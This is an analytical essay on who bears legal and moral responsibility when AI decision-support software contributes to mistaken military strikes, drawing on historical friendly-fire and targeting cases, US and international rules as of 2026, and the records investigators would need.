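Members of the data team, who chose the labels and connected the feeds, can be disciplined for ignoring an instruction. But if nobody told them to test the system on farmland, they may not have broken any rule. On Wolf's account, the people planning attacks would then have to make sure that somebody had done that test.

The analyst must follow her service's procedures and describe the evidence honestly. Under US military law, she can be punished for neglecting her duties, for example by skipping a check her orders required. If the orders required only a glance, investigators should look at whoever wrote them. The Protocol also requires armed forces to have lawyers available to advise commanders. A lawyer can be answerable for bad advice, but wrong facts in the folder can lead to disaster even when the lawyer advises well.

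The commander must satisfy herself that the target is lawful. She answers for her own decision and for crimes by her subordinates that she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

Criminal punishment is unlikely for anyone in this chain, because most war crimes require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. In 2015 the crew of a US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after mistaking it for a building the Taliban had seized. US Central Command concluded in 2016 that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because they hadn't meant to attack a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

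The state has the broadest responsibility. It answers for everything its armed forces do, and owes compensation for violations of the Protocol even if no individual committed a crime. But a reasonable mistake may not be a violation, and an injured farm worker usually has no court where they can sue a foreign army. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, without admitting legal responsibility.

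### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Philosophers have argued that learning machines make this problem worse. In a 2004 article on what he called the responsibility gap, Andreas Matthias began with the usual view that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that keeps learning can fully predict what it will do, so he argued that no human is responsible for some of the harms it causes. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He wrote that it is unfair to blame the programmer if she disclosed the weapon's limits, or the commander if the weapon truly chooses its own targets, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths.

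A target list differs because a person approves each target. The argument applies here only if that approval is too superficial to make the person responsible. If the analyst couldn't see why the software flagged the warehouse, the software's developers couldn't foresee this particular harvest, and the commander reasonably trusted a procedure that others had approved, nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. An opponent would say that someone is still to blame for choosing to use a tool whose errors nobody understood. That seems right if the army never tested the tool. If the army did test it, and wasn't careless in failing to catch the problem with harvests, the deaths look more like a tragic accident.

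In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of her cases, a control room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not that it had stuck open. Much of the public blame still fell on the operators. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives a newer example that did not involve AI. Faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran British post offices, because managers and others found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was broken.

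A mistaken strike can lead to no criminal charges, with the heaviest individual penalty going to someone in the middle of the chain. This happened after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people before AI decision-support software was in use. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. The Yugoslavia tribunal's review committee thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to pursue senior leaders for a crime, since officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six others.

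Existing law already makes a commander responsible for approving a strike, and "the system flagged it" isn't a legal excuse. Defenders of the present rules argue that command and state responsibility already cover decision-support tools, but each applies only under certain conditions. A commander is criminally liable for her subordinates' actions only if one of them committed a crime. An analyst who makes an honest mistake hasn't committed one, and software can't. State responsibility requires the breach of an obligation.

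The gap in criminal law existed before AI, but software adds more places in the chain where not knowing is reasonable, because fewer people can see how the conclusion was reached. Armies could narrow the gap by giving named people specific duties before a war starts. For example, one officer might have to certify the threshold and another the error rate in each type of terrain. Neglecting such a duty would then be an identifiable fault. The duties would have to match people's actual power, or they would create more crumple zones. It would be unfair to hold an analyst responsible for not listening to every intercepted call if her superiors expect sixty reviews an hour.

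### Patriot, Aegis and the effect of doctrine

Military doctrine can change how much people rely on similar machines. In the same report, Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Operators can set either system to leave identification to people, to identify threats and recommend engaging them, or to fire by itself unless someone intervenes.

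The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Army training relied on "rote drills", and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each contact, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. It also warned them in a training manual that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

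In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. A 2005 review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found fault with Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. In those cases Patriot was working as a decision-support system, and human approval did not prevent the mistake.

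The British inquiry into the Tornado, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, spreads the blame beyond the person who confirmed the launch. Patriot had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The classification criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and could have been much tighter for the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

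The *Vincennes* is the counterexample, because its crew overrode what the Aegis system showed them. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the claim about the climb more clearly than the claim about the identification. The ship's recordings showed a steady climb and a type of transponder code that civilian aircraft use, but that military aircraft can use too. Aegis therefore supplied data that suggested an airliner, not a definite identification. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and that it was a fighter. Fogarty thought stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part. All 290 people on the airliner died. The inquiry recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but the Pentagon decided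 against it.

The comparison makes it plausible that defaults, staffing and training affect how much people rely on a system, but it can't show by how much. Patriot crews also faced ballistic missiles, which leave less time for doubt, and nobody has counted how often each system's crews were right. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it doesn't show what that crew had learned. Still, both services wrote down how much their crews should trust the system. An army that introduces a target list also has to decide how much its users should trust it, and whoever decides shares responsibility for the result.

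### The rules in December 2026

The best-known US rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose last confirmed version dates from January 2023. Its stated purpose is to set policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems". That wording supports the earlier objection that the directive leaves out decision-support systems, and the House Armed Services Committee seems to agree. In June 2026 it proposed that the Pentagon extend the directive to AI that helps to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development. One analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said this would be a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that software that fuses data and selects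 targets should itself count as a weapon system.

The White House had meanwhile ordered its own revision of the directive. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it. Gallego (2026) sent his objections a week after the signing, before there was a new text, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of faster fielding and shorter testing. Just Security still described the update as pending in July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it, and so whether the directive now covers target lists.

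The same memorandum withdrew rules that did apply to them by rescinding National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people who accepted responsibility for the results. It also barred them from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning to the reader. EPIC, a US privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. The White House says in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that the old memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

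The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and to operate within the law. It orders new testing methods, a training curriculum and a general policy on AI in national security systems. Its paragraph on accountability makes commanders and agency heads at every level responsible, but only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. Workers in a foreign grain store would have to rely on the law of war instead.

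International rules have a similar gap. UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons since they began in 2013. Their working definition from November 2024, which Dorsey quotes, covers a system that can identify or select a target and also engage it "without intervention by a human user", so it excludes software that only produces a list of targets. Automation bias has come up in these talks, but as a problem for operators of such weapons. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 opened a wider discussion of military AI, to which Dorsey and three colleagues made a submission.

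The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy comes closer. The United States launched it, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It applies to military AI generally, including decision support, and says states should train users well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. It also calls for methods and documentation that the relevant defence personnel can audit. But it isn't legally binding, and victims can't enforce it. The June memorandum doesn't mention or withdraw it.

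Other governments use similarly broad phrases. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. These phrases can apply to a target list, but they don't establish whether 20 seconds is appropriate.

### What intelligence standards would make of a flag

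The standards for intelligence analysis are older and more specific. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which US intelligence agencies revised in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, express and explain uncertainty, and separate information from their assumptions and judgments. It also defines standard phrases for likelihood as ranges of probability. British analysts have a similar scale, the probability yardstick.

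Under the low threshold in the earlier example, a flagged building had about a 15% chance of being a weapons store. On these scales, an American analyst would have to call that "very unlikely" and a British analyst "highly unlikely". A commander who reads "very unlikely to be a weapons store" will react differently from one who sees a red box on a map, although the evidence is the same.

The US directive also bars analysts from stating their confidence in a judgment and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Many software displays show a "confidence" percentage that could mean either. The sourcing standards would also expose a call that only repeats the informant's rumour, if the analyst knows that it does.

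The June memorandum doesn't withdraw these standards, which predate the memorandum it rescinded. But they were written for intelligence reports, and it is less clear that they apply to a row on a targeting screen that goes straight to operations staff. Requiring the same wording there would be an easy reform, though it would take experiments to show whether it makes people check more.

### The record a reviewer would need

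Suppose that an investigator wants to know whether the analyst in the grain-store case was careless. The approval form will show only that she approved the target. To reconstruct her decision, the investigator would need considerably more:

| What to keep | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The list as she saw it, in its original order | Whether the screen showed a warning or hid the farm next door |
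| Scores, the threshold and the software version | Whether someone had lowered the cut-off or an update had changed the score |
| Each source and where it came from | Whether two reports repeated one rumour |
| Files opened and time spent on each | What she could have noticed |
| Changes, rejections and the reasons given | Whether reviewers ever overruled the software |
| A sample of candidates below the threshold | Which real targets the software missed |
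| Later findings about what was there | How often its flags were right |

The first row matters because a live display changes. If the system stores only current data, the investigator may see a corrected map and wonder how anyone could have missed the farm. Time records are mainly useful for ruling things out. For example, an analyst who spent forty seconds on a file can't have listened to a ten-minute call. One case can't show whether she usually checked, so an investigator would have to compare her decisions on good and bad candidates over several months.

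Some of this may soon become a legal requirement in the United States. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require the military to keep records of "target selection data and logic" and collect reports of failures and near misses, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House Armed Services Committee proposed its own programme for reporting AI incidents. Liang wrote in the summer that the Senate's framework faced an uncertain path through Congress. Even if it passes, how much it requires will depend on whether "logic" covers the analyst's reasons as well as the software's processing.

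A commander, a military investigator or an inspector general can order people to hand over such records. Congress can ask for them, and its powers have grown a little. Lawfare reports that the defence act for 2026 gives Congress more insight into the Pentagon's legal analysis of autonomous weapons and requires each intelligence agency to track the efficacy, safety and accountability of its AI. The tracking requirement could cover target-recommendation software, but only if an intelligence agency runs it.

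Secrecy makes these rules hard for outsiders to use. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09 even to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review it requires, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By 2023, officials would no longer say whether any had. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a source list could get an informant killed. Investigators with security clearance could still examine the list and publish how many reports were independent without saying who made them.

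Suppliers' contracts can create another obstacle. A company may treat its training data and test results as trade secrets. If the army buys access to a service rather than a copy of the software, the version that flagged the warehouse may no longer exist by the time anyone asks about it. The June memorandum might incidentally help. It requires contracts or other measures to stop suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval, mainly so that no company can disable a tool in wartime. The same rule should also create a record of which version was running on which day.

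The government has also been reducing suppliers' power to limit how their models are used. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic then refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. Neither safeguard covered target lists that people approve. But an "any lawful use" rule lets the state judge what is lawful, and the state also holds the records that could prove its judgment wrong.

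The families of the five grain workers are in the weakest position. They can ask for compensation, as the Syrian farm labourer Barakat did after the strike near Barisha. But they can't ask what the software showed the analyst unless they know that software flagged the warehouse.
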